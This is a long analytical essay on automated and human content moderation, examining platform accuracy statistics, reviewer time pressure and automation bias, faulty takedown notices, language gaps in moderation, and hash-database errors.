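| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 60% |

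Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because nearly all of its correct decisions are to leave harmless posts alone. Suppose that 5,000 of a million posts break a rule. With a recall of 52%, the software removes 2,600 of them and misses 2,400. With a precision of 96%, it also removes about 108 harmless posts. That is about 2,500 mistakes in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 99.75%.

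In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals worldwide was a mistake, but the company wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts on Facebook and Instagram.

The accuracy figures for TikTok, Pinterest and X can't come from a similar mix of posts. Write A for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and b for the share of tested items that broke a rule. Missed violations make up b(1 − R) of the sample, and wrongful removals make up bR(1 − P)/P. Together they must equal the overall error rate, 1 − A, which gives

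b = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

TikTok's three figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items it tested broke a rule, or if the company calculated them from different samples. If 96% did break a rule, software that removed every item would have a precision and an accuracy of 96%, while TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% and an accuracy of 91.8%. TikTok's precision is therefore a poor guide to how the same software would perform if it judged every upload. Snapchat must have used different samples or definitions for its figures, because its accuracy is lower than its precision and recall allow, whatever share of the items broke a rule.

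YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content is even stranger, because it would mean that its software missed about 666 million violations for every million items it correctly removed. YouTube may have counted a violation as missed whenever a reviewer made the final decision, even if software had found it. But that explanation fits badly with its report, where YouTube attributes far more decisions to software alone than it does in its database entries. Both of YouTube's rows are approximate because it gave ranges instead of single values.

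Agarwal and colleagues point out that EU rules don't define accuracy. A company could have reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, or it could count every removal as correct unless it reversed the decision after a complaint. The second method takes almost no work, and the company's score improves if it upholds fewer complaints. Rechecking a sample is better, but the reviewers usually have the same rulebook and training as the people who built the system. If both groups misread a rule in the same way, the company will record its wrongful removals as correct. No outside body labels the posts independently.

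Reported precision also depends on what the figure covers. Instagram's precision is 97% in the EU report but only a little over 87% in Meta's worldwide figures for an overlapping period. The EU figure covers automated removals, while the worldwide one isn't limited to them. Platforms were also supposed to break their figures down by all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered the full list, so a classifier that does badly in Maltese could easily go unnoticed.

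Outsiders could still check some claims about recall. Agarwal and colleagues give an invented example in which a company removes one million posts automatically and another 140,000 only after users report them. Even if all the automated removals were correct, recall couldn't exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%, so a company that had promised 95% would have missed its target. This limit holds however few people report posts, because unreported violations would only lower recall. But the calculation works only if the company counts correct removals by every system it runs and counts only reports that exposed real mistakes.

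### The same software on all uploads and on reported ones

The comment classifier in the earlier example caught 90% of violations, wrongly removed 1% of harmless items and had a precision of 31%. Suppose it screens one million uploads, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unlawful. It flags 900 unlawful items and 9,990 lawful ones, so its precision falls to 900 / 10,890, or about 8%.

Now suppose that users report 2,000 of the million items and that 300 of these are unlawful. That is 15%, close to the share of complaints that led to removal in Germany. If the company runs the classifier only on the reported items, it flags 270 unlawful items and 17 lawful ones, and its precision is 94%.

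The difference follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds:

odds that a flagged item is unlawful = odds before flagging × (recall / false positive rate)

Here the classifier flags 90% of unlawful items and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones (the false positive rate), so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is unlawful by 90. Among all uploads, those odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:11. Among reported items, they rise from 3:17 to about 16:1.

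The 94% is probably too high, because lawful posts that people report tend to look more like violations than other lawful posts do. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the lawful reported items, it removes 170 of them and its precision falls to 61%, which is still far better than 8%.

A deadline that starts with a notice gives the company a reason to use software on the 2,000 reported items. The company might also screen all uploads, hoping to remove unlawful material before anyone reports it and the deadline starts. In the example, with the same software and threshold, it would then catch another 630 unlawful items but also remove almost 10,000 more lawful ones, about 16 for each extra unlawful item.

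The company could avoid most of these mistakes by raising the threshold. With Facebook's reported precision and recall, it would remove 520 unlawful items and only about 22 lawful ones, but leave 480 unlawful items online. Facebook's recall may be low because it made roughly this choice. Heavy fines for missed violations would discourage companies from doing so.

### Copies, context and language models

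Hash matching largely avoids the base-rate problem, because two different files almost never share an exact fingerprint. If software wrongly matched one lawful file in ten million, ten million uploads would produce about one false match, however rare unlawful material was. But hash matching can't find new material, and exact matching misses even a re-encoded copy of a known file, because re-encoding changes the fingerprint. Looser matching tolerates such changes but makes accidental matches more likely.

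YouTube treats the two kinds of software differently. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, software removes some spam and exact re-uploads of videos the company has already reviewed, while reviewers assess the other videos that automated systems flag. If 5% of the copies of an attack video are in lawful news reports, a company that removes every match can't have a precision above 95%, however well the matching works.

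The EU database doesn't separate matching from classification, which makes it hard to tell how much judgement has moved to software. Some of TikTok's fully automated decisions may repeat a person's judgement about an earlier copy, while others may involve no human judgement of the material at all.

Language models might narrow the difference between matching and judging, because they can process a caption, the surrounding conversation and the written policy together. Meta's published results don't yet show how well they do this. Meta's reported precision covers all of its enforcement, and the fall in nudity it credits to language models could have happened even if the models also removed many harmless pictures. Neither result separately measures the models' decisions on satire, news reporting or new slang.

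If the software made 13% fewer wrong flags on the million uploads, matching the reduction in mistakes in Meta's tests, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.4%. To reach 50% precision while still catching 900 unlawful items, it could wrongly flag no more than 900 of the 999,000 lawful ones, 91% fewer than it originally did.

A language model could help more as a second check on what a cheaper classifier has flagged. Suppose it receives the 10,890 flagged items, confirms 90% of the unlawful ones and clears 90% of the lawful ones. The company then removes 810 unlawful items and 999 lawful ones, and precision rises to 45%. But this assumes the model is as accurate on items the classifier got wrong as it is on others. Meta trained its new models on its reviewers' past decisions, and if it trained the older classifiers that way too, both may misclassify the same posts.

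New cases are especially hard for software because it has few past decisions to learn from. When a group starts using a harmless word as a slur, software may miss it at first, and may later also remove ordinary uses of the word. To measure this, a company could have people label recent posts in each language without seeing the software's decision, then report precision and recall separately for familiar and new cases. An overall average would hide most of the problem, since new cases make up only a small share of posts at any one time.

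## Does a rushed human reviewer still make the decision?

When a reviewer confirms a removal that software suggested, the company's records look the same whether the reviewer studied the post or barely glanced at it. For example, we can't tell how much thought went into X's implausibly fast "manual" decisions. Under a deadline, software could therefore in effect make the decision, even though a person still approves the removal.

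### How software steers the reviewer

Software influences the outcome before the reviewer sees a post, because it selects which posts enter the review queue. The reviewer can clear a harmless post that the software flagged, but can't remove a harmful one that it missed. The flag also works as a suggestion, since a reviewer who opens a post from a queue of suspected terrorist propaganda already knows the software flagged it and has to overrule the flag to leave the post up.

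The company can also set the pace by requiring reviewers to check a certain number of posts per hour. Experts interviewed in 2024 and early 2025 told FRA that outsourced moderators have strict quotas, as well as limits on how many doubtful cases they can pass to in-house staff. These moderators have 10 to 20 seconds per post. Interviewees thought this might be enough for simple cases, but not for posts that depend on local context or use an unfamiliar dialect.

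A moderator who spends 10 to 20 seconds on each post gets through 180 to 360 posts an hour. One expert described a moderator who can escalate only one case an hour, or at most one post in 180. When any other post is doubtful, the expert said, the moderator clicks "Remove" and moves on because that is safer. A cap on escalation can therefore cause false positives even if the moderator doesn't particularly trust the software.

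### Seconds, targets and languages

Two American lawsuits describe similar time limits at TikTok. Candie Frazier, a moderator who sued in December 2021, alleged that moderators could spend at most 25 seconds on a video and watched three to ten videos at once, according to the South China Morning Post. Even three at once would leave about eight seconds of undivided attention for each. Two former moderators who sued in March 2022 also described a 25-second limit. WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022) reports that they had to be right more than 80% of the time and that their pay depended on their performance. They also had about 100 tags to consider for each video, according to Gizmodo's *TikTok Ex-Moderators Sue Over On-the-Job Trauma*.

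These are plaintiffs' allegations rather than court findings, and they are not fully consistent. Frazier described watching hundreds of videos in a 12-hour shift with 90 minutes of breaks. At 25 seconds per video, one at a time, she would have watched about 1,500, so moderators may have had more time per video on average than the limit suggests.

TBIJ (2025), an investigative newsroom, interviewed 13 current and former moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for a contractor, and reported that they had strict accuracy targets. Such a target may make reviewers more careful and encourage them to think for themselves if the company compares their answers with a specialist's, but it may make them less independent if the company rewards agreement with the software or with most of their colleagues.

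A moderator who can't understand a post has little besides the software's flag on which to base a decision. The contractor's workers in Turkey mainly cover Turkish, Kurdish, Arabic and Azerbaijani, but a post in one of these languages may still reach someone who can't understand it. A review commissioned by Meta, which FRA summarises, found that Arabic posts flagged by software in May 2021 may not have reached moderators who spoke the right dialect. FRA's interviewees said that detailed guidance is sometimes available only in English.

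In the lawsuit, Frazier blames the 25-second limit on the volume of videos, not on a law. By contrast, YouTube's German reviewers, who worked under a 24-hour legal deadline, each had about 25 complaints a day, or roughly 19 minutes per complaint. Deadlines are therefore more likely to rush reviewers during a surge, or if a company sends legal notices to its ordinary moderators.

### What happens when people have less time to consider advice

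Most experiments on time pressure have used tasks unlike moderation. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could keep working after it ended.

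The table gives results without and with the countdown. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI system alone would have scored 70%.

| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or second-best advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

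People who saw the advice first accepted much more bad advice under time pressure, but their scores hardly fell because most of the advice was good. People without advice did far worse when rushed. For a company that cares only about the average score, giving rushed reviewers advice is clearly better than giving them none. But people who saw the advice first outscored the AI system alone by seven points without a countdown and by only four with one. That drop could be due to chance, though it would also be expected if rushed people contributed less of their own judgement.

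Individual results also varied widely around the average. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how much bad advice they accepted in the first ten minutes, then looked at their scores in the second ten. The half who had accepted less bad advice generally outperformed the AI system, while the other half did not. A company could therefore have some reviewers who correct its software and others who add almost nothing, all working under the same rules.

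In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without a countdown. When they saw the advice first, they accepted bad advice 56% of the time with the countdown and 51% without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that people who had worked under the countdown kept working quickly after it disappeared. If moderators do the same, their decisions may stay hasty for a while after a surge ends.

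Time pressure can also make people follow advice less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately varied the time they had to form a first answer and the time they had to weigh an AI system's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to weigh it, while the effect of time for the first answer depended on the task. Participants mostly stuck to their first answers, so advice may need time to change someone's mind.

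The harm from time pressure can depend on whether people see the software's advice before or after they look for themselves. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the advice came first, the shorter time hurt performance with or without the software. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, the shorter time hurt only those who had no software to help them. However, Swaroop and colleagues warn that experts who have already put effort into a decision, as they would if asked to answer first, may give less attention to advice, including good advice.

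Moderators nearly always get the software's advice before they judge a flagged post, because the flag brought the post to them. A company could hide that advice by mixing in posts the software hadn't flagged, but reviewers would then spend some of their time on extra posts, most of which would be harmless.

### Do experts resist bad advice?

Professionals also accept bad advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Some participants who had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, or about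 7% in both conditions.

That 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI estimate was good, so people must have accepted a higher share of the bad advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seems to have made them worse. The average error in these cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, although 19 cases are too few to be sure. Across all images, participants also gave the AI estimate more weight when rushed.

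Even so, with the countdown, the advice reduced the average error from about 15 points to 12. But it caused 38 mistakes about the threshold and corrected only 29. The threshold result is probably more relevant to a moderator, who must either remove a post or leave it up.

Expertise offers some protection. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI estimate. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where an AI system had suggested a wrong label, and lay participants in 76%. Both groups made fewer mistakes on the same cases without the suggestion.

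*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 military cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. It found no effect of time pressure on the decisions, but participants felt slightly less responsible when rushed and when they had AI advice. The study didn't report how often participants followed wrong advice, so it is only weak evidence that they resisted it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

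Haduong and Smith (2024) studied the task closest to moderation in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them AI advice that was wrong half the time. In one condition, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, this time limit made workers significantly worse at adopting correct advice and at keeping their own correct answers.

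The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify the label, so the explanations sounded plausible whether or not the advice was right. People normally do little better than chance on this task, so participants had little basis for rejecting a confident explanation. A moderator reading an unfamiliar dialect is in a similar position. Companies that add written explanations to their review tools should therefore test them under realistic time limits.

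Reviewers are sometimes right to follow the software. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did at least as well as the aid alone, though the newer study, as its title suggests, found less of a benefit. An independent reviewer can therefore make the results worse, so a company needs reviewers who overrule the software mainly when it is wrong.

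### Why a 99% confirmation rate proves little

Suppose that software flags 1,000 posts and a reviewer confirms 990 of them. Let P be the software's precision and h the share of its wrongly flagged posts that the reviewer clears. If the reviewer never clears a real violation, then

confirmation rate = 1 − h(1 − P)

A 99% agreement rate means only that h(1 − P) is 0.01. An attentive reviewer (h = 1) with excellent software (P = 0.99) produces that result, and so does an inattentive reviewer (h = 0.05) with much worse software (P = 0.8). The same ambiguity arises when a person approves an AI agent's actions.

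| | Excellent software, attentive reviewer | Worse software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts that broke a rule | 990 | 800 |
| Flagged posts that broke no rule | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless posts the reviewer clears | 10 | 10 |
| Removals the reviewer confirms | 990 | 990 |
| Wrongful removals | 0 | 190 |
| Errors caught if the company plants 50 | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Disagreements if an accurate second reviewer rechecks 100 confirmed removals | 0 | about 19 |

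The last two rows show how a company could tell these reviewers apart. It could put falsely flagged harmless posts in the queue and count how many each reviewer clears. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls overruling wrong advice "corrective override" and following it "detrimental adherence". The company would also need posts that clearly break a rule, since a reviewer who cleared everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

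This test takes fairly little time. If one post in 100 is a planted error and the reviewer spends 15 seconds on each post, they will see 50 planted errors in about 21 hours of work. Fifty is enough to identify someone who is barely looking, but not to rank good reviewers. If a reviewer catches 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 78% to 97%. The planted posts should resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers will easily catch obvious errors, such as a holiday photo labelled as terrorism.

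In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of the posts without seeing the flag or the first decision. The weekly rechecks at YouTube's German contractor would have tested whether the first reviewers judged independently only if the second reviewers couldn't see the first decisions. The company should report agreement separately for posts the second reviewer considers harmless. If 95% of flagged posts break a rule, a first reviewer who confirms every flag will agree with an accurate second reviewer on 95% of posts overall but on none of the harmless ones.

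The overturn rate is more useful when a company compares it across conditions. If reviewers overturn 8% of flags on quiet days and 2% during surges, either the software is more accurate during surges or the reviewers are less careful. Planted errors could show which is true. To test the effect of a deadline, the company could plant errors at random times and compare the share that reviewers catch with several hours left to the share they catch with only ten minutes left.

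## What lawful material comes down, and whose is it?

A careful reviewer can stop software from removing a lawful post it has misjudged. But lawful material also comes down because a host obeys a notice without checking it, because someone sends a false notice, or because a hash database contains an entry that doesn't belong there. These causes can combine, since a false notice leads to a removal only if a host obeys it. Some of them could occur without a classifier and under any deadline, so they are still worth separating.

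### Hosts that obey bad notices

Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, tested whether hosts check notices by sending obviously flawed complaints to seven prominent websites, including search engines, news sites and a shopping portal. Most of the complaints didn't explain what harm he had suffered, and some objected to entire websites without identifying a single unlawful page. Indian rules at the time gave a host 36 hours to act on a private complaint or risk liability for its users' material.

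| Host | What Dara complained about | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine A | Three websites related to gambling | Claimed to be exempt from the rules, but removed every page of all three |
| News site B | One comment on a campaign for a new Indian state | Removed all 15 comments under the article |
| News site C | One comment in favour of legal gambling, and the article above it | Removed the comment and seven others, but kept the article |
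| Web portal D | The same three websites | Rejected the complaint, but the links disappeared anyway |
| Search engine E | The same three websites | Denied responsibility, but removed the links after seven days |
| Shopping portal F | Nappies, because they can cause a rash | Refused and threatened legal action |
| News site G | Two comments on the campaign for a new state, one of them Dara's own | Removed both |

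Six of the seven hosts therefore appear to have complied, though that count may be slightly too high, because portal D may have taken its search results from search engine E. If so, one decision removed the links from both. Two of the three websites did offer online gambling, which may have been illegal in India, so some of the removals may have been correct. The clearest mistakes were removing links to the third website, which only published papers on the mathematics of gambling, and deleting many of the 21 comments that the news sites took down although Dara hadn't complained about them.

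Nothing in Dara's account suggests that a classifier made these decisions. Search engine A's lawyers wrote a long reply explaining why it didn't have to remove the links, and the company removed them anyway. Fear of liability is a more likely reason than lack of time. Search engine A took 120 hours to reply and search engine E took a week to act, while the shopping portal sent a reasoned refusal within the 36-hour limit. But Dara had no comparison group with a longer limit, so his test can't show how much the deadline added to the pressure.

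News site C considered the complaint about its own article and replied that the article presented views on a public issue, but it didn't defend readers' comments on the same issue. Dara concludes that hosts spend their limited legal resources on the material they consider commercially important, as one would expect if a host gains little from any one user's comment. People whose material is removed may not know about the complaint. Dara contacted the three websites that search engine A had removed, and the only one that answered hadn't heard about it.

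India's rules have changed since then, and the government now sends takedown notices through a central website called Sahyog. X challenged this practice, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025 (Gupta, 2025, *How X’s Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*). A host that obeys every such notice repeats the mistakes of officials instead of those of private complainants.

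### False notices and bulk notices

Copyright owners have sent far more takedown notices than anyone else. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a host from liability if it removes material "expeditiously" after a notice, but sets no deadline in hours. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests in Lumen, a public archive of such notices. The requests covered six months, and most concerned Google's web search.

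All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In one request out of 25, the targeted material didn't match the work it had supposedly copied. If the sample was representative, the full set contained about 4.5 million such requests. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Some senders kept asking to remove pages on websites that had already closed.

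The 30% isn't a rate of over-removal, because the study examined what people asked for, not what Google did. A court might also reject many of the fair use defences, and granting a request about a closed website would remove little. Google helped fund the work and has an interest in showing that notices are unreliable, though the researchers state that no funder directed the study or reviewed its results before publication.

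For Google's image search, 70% of requests raised serious questions. But one person sent 53% of all the requests, and the researchers considered all of hers likely to be invalid. Without her requests, the rate was about 36%. She nearly doubled it, which is a good reason for platforms to track accuracy by sender.

Urban and colleagues also gathered accounts from nearly three dozen hosts and senders. Most of the hosts received few notices and still had people review them. Those that received automated notices in bulk had given up human review of nearly all requests. The law set no fixed deadline, so the number of notices was enough to push decisions towards software, which is consistent with the queueing example. Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which automated sending leads to more automated processing, and vice versa.

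Even Google, with plenty of resources, removes lawful material in response to false notices. In spring 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication, investigated a company that had bought news sites and filled them with links to gambling businesses. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) reports that the article disappeared from Google's search results within days. An anonymous sender had told Google that the article copied a story in The Verge word for word, although the two shared little beyond a broad subject. Google also removed another publication's follow-up after a second complaint. The removal didn't last, and nobody has established who sent the notices.

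A person who opened both articles would quickly have seen that the claim was false. Simple software that compares texts could also have detected this and prevented the error. Techdirt adds that Google rejects copyright notices much more readily than most companies, so the same notice might have worked for longer elsewhere.

People also use bulk complaints to remove political material. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Syrian opposition journalists accused supporters of President Bashar al-Assad of reporting their posts en masse. A former Facebook policy chief for the region said of Israeli authorities and monitoring groups, "They flood our system". Some of those complaints were probably justified, but a large volume leaves less time to review each one, which helps people whose complaints a careful reviewer would reject.

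### Why 99.7% isn't an error rate

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) tracked deleted comments on 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media and politicians, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. People sometimes cite it as proof that platforms remove almost nothing but lawful speech, and Truong and colleagues used its comment data. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, software recorded the comments under recent posts every eight or ten minutes and noted which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then judged random samples of the missing comments under national law.

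The last column below multiplies the study's two figures to give the share of all comments that were lawful and disappeared.

| | Comments that disappeared | Legal share of those | Lawful comments that disappeared, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
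| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

The study doesn't show who deleted a comment. It may have been the platform, the person who runs the page, or an author who noticed a typo. Page owners can set their own rules, and only a quarter of the pages and channels in the study published any. If the platform deleted a legal comment, the comment may still have broken the platform's terms. The legal comments include spam, such as advertisements for love spells and offers of an €850,000 donation.

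We would also expect a high legal share if the deletions had nothing to do with legality. If 99% of all comments are legal and someone deletes comments at random, about 99% of the deleted ones will be legal. To find out whether moderators were targeting unlawful speech, the researchers would also have needed to judge the legality of a sample of the comments that stayed up.

More worryingly, on average, over 56% of the missing comments were general expressions of opinion, with no insult, hate speech or advertising. It is harder to see why a platform's rules would forbid these. Commenters may have deleted some of these themselves, but the study can't show how many.

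The Future of Free Speech suggests that Germany's high legal share could reflect over-removal under the NetzDG. The last column of the table only partly supports this explanation. Lawful comments disappeared from YouTube more often in Germany than in the other two countries, but on Facebook they disappeared nearly twice as often in France as in Germany, even though the NetzDG covered both platforms. Differences between the chosen pages could explain either result, and riots after a police killing led to heated arguments in France during the study. French law also prohibits some speech that the other two countries allow, which lowers France's legal share even if moderation is the same.

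Mchangama (2024), in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, acknowledges that nobody knows who deleted the comments, but points out that Meta itself found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on in early 2024. That figure shows that Meta seldom waited for a user's report. It doesn't measure what share of the missing comments Meta removed, because it excludes everything that commenters and page owners deleted.

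### The leaked figure on Arabic

Averages can also hide large differences between languages. The best-known evidence comes from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. According to one from December 2020, described in WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. Facebook told WIRED the figure was wrong. MPR News gives the same percentage but attributes the mistakes to human moderators.

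Whoever made the mistakes, the figure probably means that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, which is a precision of 23%. It is very unlikely to mean that the company flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, because that would be most of the Arabic posts on Facebook. In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, software that caught 450 of the 500 violations and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the harmless comments would also have a precision of 23%. Terrorist posts are probably rarer than the violations in that example, so even quite a good classifier could produce the leaked figure. Showing that Arabic speakers fared worse than others would require a comparable figure for English.

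Arabic has about 30 dialects, and MPR News reports that most of Facebook's Arabic-language moderators were Moroccan and struggled with dialects from elsewhere. Some relied on Google Translate. Facebook's list of dangerous organisations included Hamas and Hezbollah, which are political parties as well as armed groups, and Facebook could remove a post for satirising a listed group or just mentioning one. One leaked document stated, "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic". During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa because it confused the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem with a terrorist group.

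### Two languages in the same conflict

In September 2021 Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to review its conduct during that war (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*). Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, had recommended that an outside body check whether Meta treated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias.

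BSR found that Meta removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. SMEX quotes BSR as finding that Meta's proactive detection rate for potentially violating Arabic content was "significantly higher". That rate alone doesn't establish that Meta removed too much, because there could have been more violations. BSR also found errors in the classifiers for Palestinian Arabic, and its review of internal records and interviews with staff showed that Meta had wrongly removed posts. In Hebrew, missed violations were "largely due to the lack of a Hebrew classifier", according to a passage quoted in a civil society statement that Human Rights Watch (2022) published.

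BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, and this result could occur without it. If a company has a classifier for only one of two languages, the classifier's wrongful removals affect only speakers of that language, while abuse in the other language stays up unless a user reports it or a moderator happens to see it. Two groups in the same conflict can then each have good evidence that the company favours the other.

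A wrongful removal could also affect a person's later posts. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that users collected "false" strikes when Meta wrongly removed their posts, and that these strikes made their other posts less visible. Counting only wrongful removals therefore understates the harm to people who post often about a conflict, such as journalists. BSR also noted that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge in posts, a shortage that arose without a legal deadline.

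BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Lawfare, Meta promised to implement ten fully and four partly, said it was assessing six more, and declined one. Meta published progress updates in September 2024 and December 2025. It has since replaced much of its review system with language models, so the 77% figure shouldn't be treated as a current error rate. An up-to-date figure is hard to find. The EU's reporting template covers accuracy in the 24 official EU languages, which don't include Arabic, Turkish or Kurdish. Accounts from Meta employees to the Guardian and from experts to FRA suggest that the problem persists.

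Some of the material lost in these conflicts may be evidence of war crimes. MPR News reports that archives of the Syrian civil war disappeared from Facebook, though it doesn't say how many videos they contained. Software can easily mistake a witness's record of an attack for a fighter's celebration of it. If the witness kept no other copy, the loss may be permanent. A host can hide a video without destroying the file, and India's 2011 rules required hosts to preserve removed material for 90 days, but war crimes investigations often take years.

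### One wrong hash

In January 2022 Facebook removed a cartoon that a Colombian user had posted 16 months earlier, during protests over a police killing. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed officers beating a person on the ground. The post had three views, and nobody had reported it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a Meta hash database, or "bank", covering criminal organisations. Meta normally required two reviewers to agree before adding an image to such a bank, but that safeguard failed. Two reviewers applying the same rules to the same violent picture may well make the same mistake.

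Software then removed identical copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, but the image stayed in the bank. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal because a reviewer decided the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong. An automated alert about the successful appeals had reached its engineers around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta deleted it only after the Board took up the case.

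Meta knew how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number. YouTube's figures from 2020, when uploaders appealed about 3% of removals, allow a very rough estimate. At that rate, 215 appeals would correspond to about 7,000 removals. If one entry in a bank leads to 7,000 removals, ten minutes spent reviewing it comes to less than a tenth of a second per post. Companies should therefore spend much longer on deciding whether to add an image to a bank than on reviewing an ordinary post.

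A mistake could spread further if companies share their hashes. CDT, a digital rights group, notes in its comments on the case (2022) that Meta takes part in a shared database run by an industry forum on terrorism. CDT considered the cartoon unlikely to qualify for that database. But a propaganda video could be added wrongly, and every company that automatically removed matches would then repeat the error.

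Meta said in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that it expected more of its teams to adopt a "circuit breaker". This stops the software from acting on an image after a small number of successful appeals, until someone reviews it again. For some established image banks, staff already removed entries with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would be confusing without context.

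A circuit breaker would probably have stopped the cartoon's removal long before the 210th successful appeal. But a circuit breaker works only if enough people appeal, and someone whose 16-month-old comment had three views may never notice that it was removed.

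## What harmful material stays up, and would faster removal help?

Takedown deadlines may cause wrongful removals. Whether they are justified despite this depends partly on how long harmful material stays up now, and on how many fewer people would see it if it were removed sooner.

### How long do illegal posts stay online?

Truong and colleagues measured the delay from publication to removal in the roughly 513,000 EU database entries for 2024 that five platforms had expressly labelled illegal. For each platform they fitted a survival curve:

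P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here P(t) is the share of these posts still online t days after publication, and τ (tau) is the average delay. Facebook's τ is 31 days, so the curve implies that e^(−7/31), or about 80%, of the posts were still online after a week.

| Platform | Entries | Average delay (τ) | Still online after a week, according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
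| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

The curve assumes that a year-old post is as likely to come down tomorrow as one uploaded today. Some posts in the data lasted much longer than the curve predicts, so Truong and colleagues consider their averages optimistic.

YouTube's average mostly reflects copyright violations, which made up 92% of its entries and stayed up for 276 days on average. Hate speech stayed up for 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, so the two platforms differ much less on the material that deadline laws usually target. Privacy violations on YouTube stayed up for 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, perhaps because people often complain about old videos.

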